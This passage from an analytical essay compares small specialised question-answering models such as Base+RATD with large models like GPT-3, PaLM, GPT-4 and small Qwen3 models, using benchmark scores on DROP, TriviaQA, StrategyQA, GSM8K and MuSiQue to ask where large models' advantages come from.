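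Differences in scoring may explain some of the small model's lead over the weaker models. The Auckland scoring program can accept a loosely worded answer, while Wang and colleagues' program takes the text after "The answer is". Base+RATD had also trained on other multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, while the prompted models were given only a few examples of such questions.

The number of parameters explains only part of a model's score. Wang and colleagues describe both versions of GPT-3 as 175-billion-parameter models, yet their scores on CommonsenseQA with a single solution differ by 32 points. Comparisons between small and large models therefore also reflect differences in training.

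### DROP, and the claim about PaLM 540B

DROP is the fairest of the three comparisons because the passage comes with the question.

| Model | F1 without worked examples | F1 with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 760 million | 14.4 | 24.0 (20 examples) |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 23.6 | 36.5 (20 examples) |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 32.5 | |
| Base, 440 million | 40.7 | |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 43.7 (doubtful) | 70.8 (one example) |
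| GPT-3.5 | | 64.1 (three examples) |
| GPT-4 | | 80.9 (three examples) |

The GPT-3 figures agree with the original GPT-3 paper. Base, given no examples, therefore beats GPT-3, which has about 400 times as many parameters and was given 20 examples. This is the small model's strongest result in these comparisons, but Base was trained on material resembling DROP and, unlike GPT-3, processes numbers digit by digit.

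GPT-3 scores only 36.5 on DROP, and arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main reason. With worked examples, it solved 98.9 per cent of two-digit subtractions and 94.2 per cent of three-digit ones. Its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent on four-digit problems, which could hurt when a question requires subtracting years. But many DROP questions involve counting or small numbers, so GPT-3 must often choose the wrong numbers or the wrong operation, a difficulty it shares with Base+RATD.

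Hartill and colleagues also state that their models approach PaLM 8B and PaLM 540B, which they list at 45.1 and 43.7, when none of the models is given worked examples. The smaller PaLM model's higher score looks like a copying error but may not be one. GPT-3's DROP scores without examples show a similar small reversal, with 24.0 at 13 billion parameters and 23.6 at 175 billion.

The scores with worked examples are more suspicious. Hartill and colleagues list 69.4 for PaLM 8B and 70.8 for PaLM 540B. The 8B score would put an 8-billion-parameter model from 2022 five points above GPT-3.5, which scored 64.1 according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It would also make the two PaLM models almost equal on DROP, although *PaLM-E* (2023) reports that they differ by 33 points on TriviaQA and by 24 on BoolQ, whose questions come with a passage. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives 70.8 as PaLM's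 score with one worked example, but Hartill and colleagues say it was obtained with five. The PaLM 8B figures are therefore best left out of any comparison, and the 43.7 needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Even if the 43.7 is correct, it doesn't show that Base handles numbers nearly as well as PaLM 540B. The *Least-to-Most* results cover 5,850 questions, exactly the number with numeric answers in DROP's development set. PaLM 540B got about 47 per cent of them right without worked examples, and Base+RATD scored 25.4.

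We can work out what this would imply if the unnamed model was PaLM and the two tests were otherwise alike. Numeric questions make up 61 per cent of DROP, so they would contribute about 29 of PaLM's 43.7 points. The remaining questions would then have an average F1 of about 38:

(43.7 − 0.61 × 47.3) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 38

Base+RATD scored about 63 on those questions, whose answers are mostly names and phrases from the passage. The overall scores were probably close because the large model was much better at numbers and the small one was much better at giving a short answer in the expected form. A single worked example apparently removes the small model's advantage, raising PaLM's overall score to 70.8. PaLM can't have learned to count or subtract from one example, so the example must mostly have shown it what kind of answer to give.

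Fine-tuning gives the small model a similar boost but needs many more examples. After training on DROP's 77,409 questions, Base+RATD scored 79.6, close to GPT-4's 80.9 with three examples. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists a system built for DROP at 88.4, and DROP was the only dataset in its comparison on which GPT-4 did not beat the best specially trained system. A small fine-tuned model was thus a serious alternative in 2023 for someone with a fixed type of question and plenty of labelled examples, but the argument for it is much weaker when the questions are unseen.

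### Where the large models' lead comes from

Large models store far more facts. Without worked examples, GPT-3 models answered more TriviaQA questions correctly with every increase in size, from 4 per cent at 125 million parameters to 64 per cent at 175 billion. With one example, PaLM answered 48.5 per cent at 8 billion parameters, 72.7 per cent at 62 billion and 81.4 per cent at 540 billion. Base answered only 8 per cent from memory. With the evidence in its input, it did about as well as GPT-3 did without it.

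A small model also loses facts more easily when it is trained further. *PaLM-E* gave PaLM further training on images and robot data. The 8-billion-parameter model's TriviaQA score fell from 48.5 to 10.1, while the 540-billion-parameter model's fell from 81.4 to 74.6. The smaller model's BoolQ score fell only from 64.7 to 61.6. It therefore lost most of the facts that TriviaQA measures but kept much of its reading ability. This gives some support to the Auckland approach of training a small model to read and leaving the facts to a search system.

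On StrategyQA, Base scores 72.8 per cent when given the annotators' short notes, almost as high as PaLM 540B with five examples and no notes. Although the notes also contain some of the reasoning, this suggests that much of PaLM's lead on this dataset comes from recalling facts and recognising which are relevant.

Large models can also pick up a new task from a few examples. The clearest evidence comes from artificial tasks that the GPT-3 researchers thought unlikely to occur in ordinary text. In one, the model had to recover a word that had random punctuation inserted between its letters. GPT-3 succeeded in 8 per cent of cases with no worked examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with 100. Smaller versions generally did worse.

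On DROP, worked examples raised GPT-3's score by 3.5 points at 125 million parameters, 9.6 at 760 million and 12.9 at 175 billion. The gain generally grew with model size, though not at every step. On TriviaQA, examples raised PaLM 540B's score by less, from 76.9 to 81.4, as one would expect if they mainly teach the form of an answer and can't supply missing facts. Base+RATD can also learn a new form of answer, but only through further training, as it did with IIRC's numerical questions.

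Written reasoning is the third advantage, and it helps most with calculation. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that PaLM 540B solved 12.5 per cent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems when it answered directly and 43.0 per cent when a short instruction prompted it to reason step by step. Voting, which takes the most common answer from several attempts, raised this to 70.1 per cent. The prompts contained no worked examples, so the model already had the ability and needed only the instruction to use it. On SVAMP, a set of easier word problems, the instruction helped only when combined with voting.

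Reading tasks with numbers show a similar gain. Huang and colleagues found that PaLM 540B scored 60.0 on DROP when its worked examples gave only answers and 70.6 when they included reasoning. On StrategyQA, written reasoning by itself added no more than 2.5 points. A yes/no question about a battery's melting point is hard because the model has to know the facts, and writing out its reasoning doesn't help much if it doesn't.

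In 2022, this advantage depended heavily on size. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, solved only 4.1 per cent of the GSM8K problems with written reasoning, and voting raised this to 7.3. Wang and colleagues report that PaLM 540B solved 56.5 per cent with written reasoning and 74.4 with voting. On StrategyQA, UL2 remained barely above chance with or without voting, since voting helps little when a model's individual solutions are little better than guesses.

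### Small general-purpose models in 2026

These comparisons cover models from 2020 to 2023. Frontier models are now far stronger than GPT-4, so its 80.9 on DROP no longer reflects what the best large models can do. Small general-purpose models, such as those in the Qwen3 family, now learn from much more text than BART did, train on the outputs of larger models and can write out their reasoning. This raises the question of whether they have overtaken the specialised models of 2023.

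The closest comparison is on MuSiQue, with evidence found by search. The 2026 scores come from Liu and colleagues, who trained small Qwen3 models to look everything up.

| Model | Trained on other MuSiQue questions | F1 on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 440 million | Yes | 24.3 |
| Base+RATD without the MuSiQue RATD examples, 440 million | Yes | 28.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, before search training | No | 8.7 |
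| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, after search training | No | 22.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, after search training | No | 29.2 |

The small Qwen3 model did far worse than the 2023 models before search training and was roughly level with Base afterwards. The comparison is unfair in both directions. The Auckland models had practised on MuSiQue questions, while the Qwen3 models had trained only on HotpotQA in this stage. But a 32-billion-parameter model condensed every document before the small Qwen3 models read it, whereas Base read the retrieved fragments itself.

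On this evidence, current small models have not clearly surpassed the specialised ones at multi-hop questions. They have caught up while using less training on the particular dataset, which matters to anyone who can't collect thousands of similar questions. The Pleias-RAG results on 2WikiMultiHopQA suggest that specialised training still helps at this size.

A clear improvement is more likely in numerical reading. Newer small models train on large amounts of mathematics and can write out a subtraction before answering, which Base cannot do. At least one of them would very likely beat Base+RATD's 25.4 on DROP's numeric questions. A proper test would give a current model the same passages without worked examples, score it with the same program, and then repeat the run with written reasoning switched off. It should also include IIRC, which was less like the Auckland training material.

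The separate contributions of more data, distillation and written reasoning are harder to measure, because a model such as Qwen3-0.6B combines all three from the start. Li's results suggest that any general improvement at a given size must come mainly from skills other than factual recall. Well-chosen examples from a teacher model helped Liu and colleagues' search models. Jayadas and colleagues' model improved greatly without a teacher, though its original training may already have included distillation from larger models. The benefits of distillation and written reasoning don't simply add up, because training the smallest models to copy long written reasoning often makes them worse at mathematics.

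These results come from different models and tests, so they can't be treated as shares of a single total. To measure each ingredient's share, researchers would have to train the same small model several times, leaving out a different ingredient each time, as Hartill and colleagues did for DROP.
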